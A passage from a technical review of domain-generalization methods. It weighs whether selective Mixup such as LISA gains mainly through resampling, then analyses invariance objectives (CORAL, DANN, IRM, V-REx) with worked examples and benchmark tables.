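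$$\tfrac14\tilde\Delta\ \text{(plain training)},\qquad \tfrac14\Delta\ \text{(intra-label)},\qquad \operatorname{var}(\lambda)\,\Delta\ \text{(intra-domain)}.$$

For example, each image might be described by two noisy measurements with independent errors of equal size, one of the bird (on average 1 for a waterbird, 0 for a landbird) and one of the background (on average 1 for water, 0 for land). The background measurement averages 0.95 for waterbirds and 0.05 for landbirds, so $\tilde\Delta=(1,\,0.9)$. Because the bird measurement is noisy, the background helps predict the label, and a model from plain training uses both measurements. Within a domain, the background measurement has the same average for both classes, so $\Delta=(1,\,0)$, and a model trained on either kind of LISA pair does not use the background. Ordinary Mixup fits the same line as plain training. By the theorem, LISA has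 a lower worst-group error than plain training or Mixup if the domain is strongly linked to the label and there is enough data.

The theorem does not compare LISA with balanced sampling, which also removes the link between class and background, but without blending images. If training draws the same number of images from each of the four combinations of bird and background, the background averages 0.5 for both classes, and the covariance is again $\tfrac14\Delta$.

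### LISA's results

Yao and colleagues tested LISA on four datasets whose test domains all appear in training, but in different proportions. This is easier than strict domain generalization. The score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and domain where the model does worst. Their version of ColoredMNIST treats the two digit colours as the domains. CelebA contains celebrity photos in which hair colour and gender are linked. CivilComments contains online comments that mention various demographic groups and are labelled toxic or not. One baseline, upweighting, gives errors on rare groups more weight in the loss.

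| Dataset | Plain training | Mixup | Upweighting | Mixup + upweighting | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 0.0% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 56.2% | 88.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 46.4% | 83.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 66.1% | 72.6% |

LISA scores highest in every row, but upweighting alone produces 80% to 95% of LISA's improvement over plain training. LISA leads the better of the two upweighted methods by only 1.2 to 3.4 points.

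LISA also balances the groups. According to the training details, each step on these datasets samples a batch from every group, so rare groups appear as often as common ones. LISA therefore differs from plain training in both its sampling and its mixing.

Yao and colleagues also tested the methods on versions of three datasets with groups of equal size. LISA had no consistent advantage there. It scored 73.2% against 73.7% for plain training on ColoredMNIST, 87.1% against 88.1% on Waterbirds, and 87.2% against 86.1% on CelebA. They take this as evidence that LISA works by removing misleading links rather than by simple augmentation. The result fits the rival explanation just as well, because balancing the groups already removes the links and leaves little for blending to improve.

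The evidence for blending is better on five datasets with unseen test domains. LISA used only intra-label pairs there, and beat plain training by 0.9 points (on Amazon reviews from new reviewers) to 6.8 points (on Camelyon17 tissue slides). On Camelyon17, FMoW satellite photos and RxRx1 cell images, Yao and colleagues got the best results by pairing images of the same class regardless of domain. Such pairs leave the proportions of all classes and domains unchanged, so resampling can't explain these gains.

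Breaking the link between domain and label can't explain all of the gains either. Yao and colleagues measured that link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.87 on Waterbirds but only 0.0004 on Camelyon17 and 0.007 on RxRx1, so those two datasets had almost no link to break. The same-class rule still mattered on RxRx1, which has 1,139 classes. Ordinary Mixup lowered accuracy there from 29.9% to 26.5%, while same-class pairs raised it to 31.9%. The Camelyon17 gain is less certain because scores there vary widely between runs.

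### The feature gap under Mixup and LISA

Yao and colleagues also measured the divergence between domains' features within each class, including for ordinary Mixup, where such measurements are rare. Compared with plain training, Mixup made the divergence 2.6 times as large on ColoredMNIST and 10% larger on Waterbirds. It reduced the divergence by 5% on Camelyon17 and left it about the same on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photos with different backgrounds. Blending random pairs therefore did not reliably bring the domains' features closer together.

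LISA reduced the divergence on all four datasets, by 75% on ColoredMNIST, 47% on Waterbirds, 8% on Camelyon17 and 7% on MetaShift. The two largest reductions were on the datasets where LISA also balanced the groups. This comparison did not include upweighting, so it is unclear how much of those reductions came from blending examples.

### How pairing changes the training data

*Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2024; first posted in 2023) explains how pairing rules change the sampling. The first example in each pair is drawn at random from the dataset, so the class proportions among first examples match the data. The rule restricts which examples can be chosen as partners. The class proportions in the network's training input are the average of those among first examples and those among partners.

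A same-class rule leaves the class proportions unchanged. With two classes, a different-class rule makes them exactly equal, because each pair contains one example of each. For more classes, Teney and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 states that different-class pairing never makes the proportions less even:

$$H(p)\le H\!\left(\tfrac12(p+\tilde p)\right).$$

Here $p$ is the list of class proportions in the data, $\tilde p$ is the same list for the partners, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally common.

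Suppose classes A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, and each partner is a random draw from all examples of the other two classes. When the first example is an A, the partner is a B two thirds of the time and a C one third of the time, because B is twice as common as C. Adding up the cases gives

$$\tilde p_A=0.2\cdot\tfrac{0.7}{0.8}+0.1\cdot\tfrac{0.7}{0.9}\approx0.25,$$

$$\tilde p_B=0.7\cdot\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\cdot\tfrac{0.2}{0.9}\approx0.49,$$

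$$\tilde p_C=0.7\cdot\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}+0.2\cdot\tfrac{0.1}{0.8}\approx0.26.$$

Averaging these with the original proportions gives about 48%, 34% and 18%. The entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.48 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes. The formula in Teney and colleagues' proof instead describes picking one of the other classes with equal probability and then an example from it, which would give 42.5%, 30% and 27.5%. The theorem holds for both procedures.

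A rule that pairs examples from different domains evens out the domains in the same way. Rules that combine class and domain can change the makeup of the data much more, as the group sizes in Waterbirds show. The table gives each group's share of the examples drawn, before any blending.

| Group | Original data | Intra-label pairs | Intra-domain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over land | 73% | 38% | 37% |
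| Landbirds over water | 4% | 38% | 13% |
| Waterbirds over land | 1% | 12% | 37% |
| Waterbirds over water | 22% | 12% | 13% |

Both LISA rules remove the link between bird and background through the choice of pairs alone. With intra-label pairs, half of each class appears over water. With intra-domain pairs, half of the birds over each background are waterbirds, so the two classes are also equally common overall. Only 56 training images show waterbirds over land, and intra-domain pairing samples each of them about 32 times as often as plain training.

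### The same pairs without blending

To separate the effect of resampling from that of blending, Teney and colleagues selected pairs as usual but put both examples into the batch unblended. They then dropped half of the examples at random to keep the batch size the same. Any difference between this control and plain training must come from resampling, and any further difference between the control and selective mixing must come from blending. Earlier studies of selective mixing had not included this control.

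The experiments covered five datasets and every combination of same or different class and domain for the paired examples. The main experiments were repeated with nine random seeds. The importance of blending varied a lot between datasets.

On **Waterbirds**, resampling explains the whole gain. Ordinary Mixup did worse than plain training. The best selective rule was LISA's intra-domain rule, which pairs examples from the same domain but different classes. It did no better than drawing all four groups equally often without blending. The rules also ranked similarly with and without blending. These findings come from a linear classifier on frozen ResNet-50 features, but training the whole network gave similar results.

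On CivilComments, the same rule was clearly the best of the selective mixing rules, but it worked even better when the paired examples were not blended. None of the many other combinations of pairing, blending and resampling beat drawing all groups equally often. Teney and colleagues still list CivilComments among the datasets where mixing is useful, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

The task in the **arXiv** dataset is to predict which of 172 subject categories a preprint belongs to, given its title. The test papers come from later years than the training papers. Every selective rule beat plain training even without blending, ordinary Mixup also helped, and the two effects added up. Accuracy rose as the class proportions in training came closer to those in the test data, and blending added a roughly constant amount. As a check, Teney and colleagues resampled the training data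 to match the test proportions exactly, which is impossible in practice because it requires the test labels. The result fell on the same trend line. Making all 172 classes equally common greatly reduced accuracy, because the test proportions were closer to the original training proportions than to equal shares.

In **MIMIC-Readmission**, the task is to predict from hospital records whether a patient will return within 15 days. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who was not readmitted. Resampling to equal classes helped as much as using different-class pairs without blending, and blending those pairs helped slightly more. Teney and colleagues conclude that the effects of mixing and resampling are independent here too. But when they combined equal-class resampling with ordinary Mixup, removing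 the blending made almost no difference, so blending adds at most a small gain on this dataset.

They attribute the gains on MIMIC to class proportions closer to those in the test data. The larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. The best methods drew it 64.3% of the time, which fits this explanation. Different-class pairing also helped, even though it draws the larger class 50% of the time, which is further from 66.5% than the original 78.2% was. A more likely reason for that gain is that the score weights both classes equally, whatever their proportions.

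The best evidence that blending itself helps comes from Yearbook, where the task is to classify school portraits as male or female, with training photos from 1930 to 1970 and test photos from later decades. Ordinary Mixup did slightly worse than plain training. Without blending, only pairing rules that included "different class" helped, which fits the resampling explanation. With blending, the same-class rule did significantly better than plain training. That rule does not change the class proportions, so the gain must come from the blends. Same-class mixing combined with equal-class resampling gave the best result.

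The gain from same-class pairs on Yearbook resembles the gains Yao and colleagues found on RxRx1 and FMoW. A blend of two examples from one class keeps that class as its label, which avoids much of the label conflict in ordinary Mixup. This may be why same-class pairs help where random pairs don't, though neither paper tests that explanation.

### Reversing the Yearbook data

If selective mixing helps because it evens out the classes, it should reduce accuracy when the classes are less balanced in the test data than in the training data. Teney and colleagues checked this by swapping the two periods in Yearbook, training the network on photos from 1970 to 2010 and testing it on the older ones. The classes are less balanced in the older photos, so sampling the classes equally moved the training data away from the test data. The methods that had improved accuracy on the original dataset now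 reduced it.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it tests a prediction that the usual account of selective mixing doesn't make. However, it doesn't test resampling alone, because swapping the periods also changes which photos the network learns from. Taken literally, the finding also applies to same-class mixing, which had helped on the original data. Resampling can't explain why same-class mixing would become harmful, since that method doesn't change the class proportions.

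The experiment also shows how much the benefit of different-class rules depends on the benchmark. In all five datasets, either the classes are more balanced in the test data than in the training data, or the score treats all groups as equally important. Teney and colleagues call this an accidental property of the datasets. Someone who deploys a model usually doesn't know in advance whether the classes will become more or less balanced.

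### Limits and later work

Teney and colleagues tested only the simplest form of selective mixing, so it is unknown how resampling affects methods that add loss terms, for example to make features similar across the blended examples. They also chose the five datasets because selective mixing had already worked on them, so the reversed Yearbook data are their only test of the predicted failure. To save computing time, they used small models or frozen features for several datasets. In the 2023 preprint, they attributed "much of" the improvements in earlier work to resampling, but they changed this to "some of" in the 2024 published version.

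Differences between code bases also make published results hard to compare. Teney and colleagues found that published scores varied considerably even for supposedly identical methods, and that the LISA code contained unexplained constants, which they could not clear up with its developers. They therefore reran every baseline in one code base and did not compare their results with published scores. This makes their comparison of blended and unblended pairs more reliable, but it also means their results don't directly show what share of LISA's published gains came from resampling.

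Later papers acknowledge the resampling explanation more often than they test it. *Selective Mixup Fine-Tuning for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2024) notes that resampling often performs nearly as well as mixing, and *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) repeats the point, both in reviews of related work. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) applies selective mixing to software that chooses exam questions for each student. It compares three pairing rules and finds that pairs from different groups work best, but it blends the pairs under all three rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pairing from that of blending.

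*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent check. In its text benchmark, LISA beat both plain training and Mixup on average but did no better than discarding examples until the groups were balanced. The benchmark did not include the unblended control either.

Resampling probably matters much less on PACS. With sketches held out, photos, paintings and cartoons make up 28%, 34% and 39% of the training images, and different-domain pairing would change these shares only to 29%, 34% and 37%. Under the DomainBed protocol, even that small change disappears because plain training already draws equally from every domain, a practice Tan and colleagues adopted for their own benchmark. Gains or losses from inter-domain Mixup on PACS are therefore more likely to come from the blending itself, but Teney and colleagues did not run their control on any DomainBed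 dataset.

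## Invariance-based training, and how it compares with mixing

Mixing and resampling change the training examples. Invariance-based training instead adds a term to the loss that penalizes differences between domains. This term can penalize several kinds of difference, and a network that relies on a misleading cue can satisfy one invariance criterion but not another.

### Four invariance objectives

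The network consists of a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a classifier $w$ that predicts from them. Let $R_e$ be the average loss on training domain $e$. Each objective below combines the sum of the $R_e$ with a penalty or constraint, and the experimenter chooses the penalty weight, $\lambda$ or $\beta$.

**CORAL** holds the means and covariances of the features constant across domains. In the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use, the loss is, apart from scaling constants,

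$$\sum_e R_e+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average feature vector in domain $i$ and $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the features.

**DANN** goes further and tries to hold the whole distribution of features constant. A rival network $D$ looks at the features and predicts the domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\max_D\;\sum_e R_e+\lambda\sum_e E_e\left[\log D_e(\Phi(x))\right].$$

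$D_e$ is the probability that the rival assigns to the correct domain. Training the rival raises this probability, and training the feature extractor lowers it, until the features no longer reveal the domain.

**IRM** holds the best classifier constant. The features may have a different distribution in each domain, but one classifier on top of them must be optimal in every domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for all } e.$$

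Solving for every domain's best classifier at each training step is impractical, so *Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\sum_e\left\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\rVert^2.$$

In this practical version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ is a single number fixed at 1. The gradient is nonzero when scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the loss in domain $e$, which means the prediction isn't optimal there. A more obvious penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and each domain's own best classifier, doesn't work. The network should shrink a misleading feature to zero, but as it does, each domain's best classifier puts an ever larger weight on that feature, and the distance grows without bound.

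**V-REx**, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), holds the error level constant by penalizing the variance of the losses across the $m$ training domains:

$$\sum_e R_e+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

### What each objective does with a misleading colour

The four objectives differ on the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, where shape is the stable cue and colour the misleading one. The table compares a network that uses only colour with one that uses only shape.

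| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the two training domains | 20%, 10% | 25%, 25% |
| Error in the test domain | 90% | 25% |
| Difference in feature mean and variance (CORAL) | 0 | 0 |
| Best accuracy of a domain classifier (DANN) | 50% | 50% |
| IRM penalty | 0.039 | 0 |
| Variance of the errors (V-REx) | 0.0025 | 0 |

Half of the digits are red in both training domains, so colour alone doesn't reveal the domain. The colour-only network therefore satisfies CORAL and DANN perfectly, but it fails on the test domain.

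Alignment can even lead the network to discard shape and keep colour, the wrong feature. Shape and colour match in 65% of the images in one domain and 70% in the other. If the features contain both, a domain classifier can use only this small difference, which the network can remove by discarding either one. Discarding shape leaves an average training error of 15%, while discarding colour leaves 25%, so training favours discarding shape. Aligning the features within each class, as C-DANN does, would help, because colour agrees with the label at different rates in the two domains.

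V-REx penalises the colour rule because its errors differ between the training domains. The colour rule has a total training error of 0.30 and the shape rule 0.50, so a penalty weight above $0.20/0.0025=80$ gives the shape rule the lower objective. Equal errors are desirable because a trend across the training domains may continue beyond them. The colour rule's error rises from 10% to 20% as colour's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80%. Weights of 2 and −1 on the two errors give $2\times20\%-10\%=30\%$, which is the error in a domain with 70% agreement. Weights of 8 and −7 give 90%, the error in the reversed domain. An average with positive weights cannot exceed 20%, so the mixtures of domains in the convex-hull argument cannot produce these higher errors. The shape rule's error is 25% under any weights that add up to 1.

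IRM penalises the use of colour because colour's reliability differs between the training domains. If shape, colour and label are coded as +1 or −1, and the label is predicted as $a$ times the colour, the value of $a$ that minimises squared error is 0.6 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second. The compromise of 0.7 is too large for the first and too small for the second, which gives gradients of 0.14 and −0.14 and the penalty in the table. For shape, the best multiplier is 0.5 in both domains, so using shape incurs no penalty. IRM needs a loss that depends on the confidence of predictions, as squared error does. If the loss depended only on whether each yes-or-no answer was correct, following the colour would be the best way to use it in both training domains, and IRM would not penalise it.

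### When the guarantees fail

Full alignment causes errors when class proportions differ between domains. In PACS, houses and people make up 43% of the photos but only 6% of the sketches. If a network's features had exactly the same distribution for photos and sketches, its error rates on the two domains would add up to at least 36 percentage points. C-DANN avoids this conflict, but it did no better than DANN on PACS in DomainBed (82.6% against 83.6%). *Localized Adversarial Domain* (2022) reports that DANN can also collapse the feature space, though less severely on a wildlife dataset with 323 domains, probably because the rival network is hard to train on so many domains and has little influence.

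V-REx fails when some domains are noisier than others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* contains a regression problem that shows this, although its purpose there is to motivate IRM. A cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$, which in turn produces a side effect $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The stable rule, $Y=X_1$, has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. The rule $0.07X_1+0.93X_2$ has errors of about 0.91 and 0.96. These are both lower and more equal, so this rule has a lower V-REx loss than the stable rule at every penalty weight. If an intervention in a test domain sets $X_2$ to a million, the rule's prediction is off by about 930,000. IRM gives the stable rule a penalty of zero, because the best multiplier for $X_1$ is 1 in both domains. CORAL and DANN would penalize using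 $X_1$ unchanged as a feature, because its variance differs between the domains.

The original V-REx paper acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a noisy domain from one the model has underfitted. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx's penalty lacked theoretical support. They proposed a slightly different penalty, with a rule for setting its weight.

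IRM needs enough training domains. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, each domain contributes one equation that an invariant predictor must satisfy, so $m$ domains still leave a family of solutions with at least $d-m$ dimensions. With the 2,048 features a ResNet-50 produces and three training domains, that is at least 2,045 dimensions. Training then picks the solution with the lowest training loss, which may well use misleading features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, for a linear model, a predictor that uses the misleading features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than the invariant one if there are no more training domains than misleading features. IRM's original guarantee, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* summarizes it, also covers only linear models, under conditions on the data and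 the training domains.

IRM also requires the domains' features to overlap, because it compares how a feature value relates to the label in different domains and can do this only for values that occur in more than one. If no photo has the same features as a sketch, a single classifier can apply one rule to photos and an unrelated rule to sketches and still be optimal in both, so IRM's constraint rules out nothing. The V-REx paper points out that when only the inputs shift and their relation to the label stays the same, the raw input already satisfies IRM's condition, so there is no reason to expect IRM to beat plain training. Most of the shift in PACS is of this kind.

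For classification, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proved a more negative result in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021): no method can guarantee success, even for linear rules, when the features that determine the label take values in the test domain that never occurred in training. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) is more favourable to IRM. It gives conditions under which the invariant predictor is the right target, and notes that plain training fails to find it in many cases.

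The practical version of IRM has another loophole. In the two-bit problem, with a linear rule and squared error, shape alone is the only useful predictor with zero penalty. But if shape agreed with the label 90% of the time instead of 75%, the prediction $0.63\times\text{shape}+0.33\times\text{colour}$ would also have zero penalty, however strongly colour was linked to the label. Its training loss would be lower than that of shape alone, but its squared error in the reversed domain would be 0.76, compared with 0.36 for shape. The yes-or-no answers would be the same, because shape has the larger weight. IRM's original constraint, with an unrestricted classifier, would reject this predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* examines this type of failure in detail.

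### DomainBed scores under equal tuning

The 2021 version of DomainBed compares fourteen methods, using 58,000 trained networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran every experiment for this version, so the scores differ slightly from those in the first. The table shows accuracy with training-domain validation, with standard errors over three repetitions. It omits RotatedMNIST, where all six methods shown scored between 97.7% and 98.0%, but the average includes it.

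| Dataset | Plain training | Inter-domain Mixup | CORAL | DANN | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.2 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.3 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 78.3 ± 0.2 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 |
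| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.9 ± 0.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 46.4 ± 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 38.3 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 33.6 ± 2.9 |
| Average | 66.6 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.6 |

With only three repetitions, a difference between two methods must be almost three times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. On OfficeHome, CORAL's lead of 2.2 points over plain training and Mixup's lead of 1.6 points are both significant. On DomainNet, CORAL's small lead is significant, as are the losses of 1.7 points for Mixup and 2.6 for DANN. IRM and V-REx lost about 7 points there, but their scores varied too much for these losses to be significant. DANN's loss on PACS is significant. No difference on VLCS or TerraIncognita is, and the differences on ColoredMNIST are too small to matter. Given the number of comparisons, a few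 of the significant results could be due to chance.

CORAL beats Mixup clearly only on DomainNet, by 2.3 points. On OfficeHome and PACS, its lead over Mixup is within the noise.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that no improvement over plain training is statistically significant. This is plausible for the averages but hard to reconcile with CORAL's result on OfficeHome. They also repeat their claim that no method beats plain training by more than one point on average, but with leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL averages 65.0% and plain training 63.2%. Almost two thirds of that lead comes from TerraIncognita and ColoredMNIST, where the scores vary most. They advise practitioners to use either plain training or CORAL.

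One reason for the similar scores is that most of these methods are nearly the same as plain training when the penalty weight is close to zero. If the selection rule picks a weak penalty, the comparison gives little evidence about how a strong one would perform. This is a serious problem on ColoredMNIST, where a model that relies on colour scores very well on validation data from the training domains. With test-domain validation, IRM scored 67.7% and V-REx 67.0%, while plain training, Mixup, CORAL and DANN all scored between 57.0% and 58.6%. The two-bit calculation predicts this split, but a practitioner would need labelled test data to obtain it.

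Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, tried to fix the selection problem without test data. They train a network to extract whatever reveals the domain once the label is known, which on ColoredMNIST is mainly colour. For each image, they find another with a similar extracted value but a different label, and add it to the batch. They balance the validation set in the same way, so a model that relies on colour no longer scores well on it. Plain training on the balanced data reached 71.2% accuracy on ColoredMNIST, averaged over the three test domains, and 69.7% on the reversed domain, against a ceiling of 75% for a shape-only model. The method resembles the different-class pairing in selective mixing, but without blending or an invariance penalty.

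DomainBed may favour some methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that researchers could use test results to choose the range of hyperparameters in advance, and the standard protocol would not detect this.

The baseline has also improved since 2021. *ERM++* (2023) keeps the ordinary loss but starts from better pretrained weights, tunes the length of training and then retrains with the validation data included. It beat the best specialized methods of the time by about one point across five DomainBed datasets. The published version, *ERM++* (2025), reports gains of over 4% on DomainNet's sketch and clipart domains. ERM++ also averages model weights, so its lead can't be credited to better tuning alone. Still, beating only the 2021 baseline is now weak evidence for a new method.

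### Results by type of shift

An average over DomainBed hides differences between types of shift, because only one of its seven datasets consists mainly of correlation shift. Ye and colleagues ran the same methods on datasets of both types, using a ResNet-18 for everything except ColoredMNIST. The first three datasets below show mainly diversity shift, and the last three show mainly correlation shift.

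| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | ColoredMNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 |
| Inter-domain Mixup | 79.8 ± 0.6 | 63.3 ± 0.5 | 39.8 ± 0.3 | 27.6 ± 1.8 | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 72.5 ± 1.5 |
| CORAL | 81.6 ± 0.6 | 63.8 ± 0.3 | 38.3 ± 0.7 | 30.0 ± 0.5 | 86.3 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 1.0 |
| DANN | 81.1 ± 0.4 | 62.9 ± 0.6 | 39.5 ± 0.2 | 24.5 ± 0.8 | 86.0 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 1.7 |
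| IRM | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 0.2 | 42.0 ± 1.8 | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |
| V-REx | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 63.5 ± 0.1 | 40.7 ± 0.7 | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |

IRM and V-REx roughly double the accuracy of plain training on ColoredMNIST when scored only on the reversed domain. DANN does worse than plain training, as expected if alignment encourages the network to discard shape. The gains of IRM and V-REx are less impressive because Ye and colleagues chose these models on test data, and because a network that ignores the image and guesses would score about 50%. A method that matches features by maximum mean discrepancy scored 50.7%, which may be just guessing.

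On the more realistic NICO (photos of animals and vehicles in various settings) and CelebA, no method in the table differs from plain training by more than the noise. Ye and colleagues link IRM's failure there to Rosenfeld and colleagues' theory that IRM improves on plain training only when the test data are sufficiently similar to the training data.

On TerraIncognita, CORAL scored 1.5 points above plain training in DomainBed but 4.3 points below it in this benchmark. Mixup also went from slightly above plain training to 2.8 points below it. The network, the augmentation and several training details differ between the benchmarks, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversals.

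Ye and colleagues summarize their results with a score that adds a point when a method beats plain training by more than plain training's standard error, and subtracts one when it trails by more than that. The score ignores the method's own uncertainty, so CORAL gets a point on PACS for 81.6 ± 0.6 against plain training's 81.5, whose standard error rounds to zero. Their main conclusion, that no method consistently beats plain training on both types of shift, doesn't depend on this score.

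Wiles and colleagues created three types of shift in six image datasets with known attributes, such as shape and colour or the hospital that supplied a slide. In the first, an attribute and the label go together in most of the training data. In the second, some attribute values are rare in training, and in the third they are absent. They compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models.

Augmentation and pretraining usually helped more than invariance objectives. When an attribute was misleading, the most consistent method was training a generative network, CycleGAN, to change that attribute in existing images. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best when attribute values were rare, and pretraining and standard ImageNet augmentation were the most consistent methods when values were absent. Wiles and colleagues grouped IRM, CORAL, DANN and inter-domain Mixup as domain generalization methods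 and found that the group offered limited gains, rarely much larger than those from ordinary augmentation. DANN was generally the best of the more complex methods and one of the two best approaches on Camelyon17's tissue slides.

DANN does much better in Wiles and colleagues' study than in DomainBed. This may be partly because DomainBed gives every method ImageNet pretraining, whereas Wiles and colleagues treat pretraining as a separate method. Their second and third shifts also change how common an attribute is without tying it to the label, so full alignment doesn't conflict with the class proportions.

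The choice of augmentation mattered a lot, since random colour changes were essential on two artificial datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. The choice of label could matter too. On dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, every method generalized perfectly to unseen shapes when predicting colour, but not to unseen colours when predicting shape.

Results outside images are similar, with one exception in DANN's favour. *GOOD*, by Gui, Li and colleagues, is a benchmark of 11 graph datasets, in which each example is a network of points, such as the atoms of a molecule. In its HIV dataset, the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the virus. When the domains are molecular scaffolds, nearly all methods score about the same as plain training, according to GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which averages ten runs. When the domains are molecule sizes, DANN scores 62.4 against 59.2 for plain training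 under a shift in the inputs, and 65.2 against 61.9 when the relation between input and label also changes. Both differences are more than twice their standard error.

### Diversity and correlation shift together

Most of these benchmarks isolate one type of shift, but a deployed model can face both at once. A training domain might contain a strong misleading cue and only a few examples that contradict it, while the test domain reverses the cue and adds unfamiliar variation. IRM and V-REx use domain averages, which those few examples barely affect.

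Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, address this with a method called ECTR. It builds on *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), a variant of IRM. ECTR penalizes the absolute value of the IRM gradient rather than its square, and a second network gives more weight to difficult examples within each domain. The objective is

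$$\min_\Phi\max_{\theta,\lambda}\;\frac1m\sum_e\Big(R_{e,\theta}+\lambda\left|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_{e,\theta}\right|-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_e\Big).$$

$R_{e,\theta}$ is the weighted loss in domain $e$, and $\theta$ are the parameters of the weighting network. $\mathrm{KL}_e$ measures how far the weights are from uniform, and penalizing it keeps a few examples from getting most of the weight. Without the invariance term, the ideal weight of an example with loss $\ell$ is proportional to $e^{\ell/\beta}$. An example with a loss of 2.1 then gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1 if $\beta$ is 1, but only 1.2 times the weight if $\beta$ is 10. The prediction loss and the test for invariance use the same weights, so examples that contradict the cue affect both.

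Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a stable feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time. In the hardest version, a misleading feature agrees with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 20% and 0.1% of the time in the test domains. Feature noise also increases about tenfold or more.

| Version of the method | Worst-group accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
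|---|---|---|---|
| ECTR | 73.6% | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Weights not separated by domain | 72.5% | 68.3% | 64.1% |
| No penalty on uneven weights | 72.2% | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Weights used for prediction only | 70.3% | 65.0% | 60.5% |

The results support using the same weights in both places, and the benefit grows with the shift. But the results are averages of three runs without error bars, and every version reweights the examples, so they don't show what reweighting adds to invariance training. In a separate five-run experiment in the same hard setting, ECTR's accuracy in the worst test domain was 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. It beat V-REx in overall test accuracy in all five runs, but only by 2.3 points on average. The first experiment measures accuracy by group and the second by domain, but that difference hardly seems enough to explain the drop from 68% to 42%.

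On real data, the clearest gain comes from invariance training itself. In a version of CelebA where smiling is artificially linked to gender, worst-group accuracy was 47.1% for plain training, 72.2% for IRM, 72.8% for the 2025 variant and 73.6% for ECTR. The differences among the last three are within the noise. Plain training had no access to the gender labels that define the domains, and the comparison includes no balanced sampling, which accounted for most of LISA's gain on another version of CelebA. With deliberately corrupted training labels, Wang and colleagues also tested a version without reweighting. ECTR's score was within one standard deviation of that version's in four of the five conditions they highlight. In the fifth, ECTR's error in predicting house prices was 9% lower on average but varied widely between runs.

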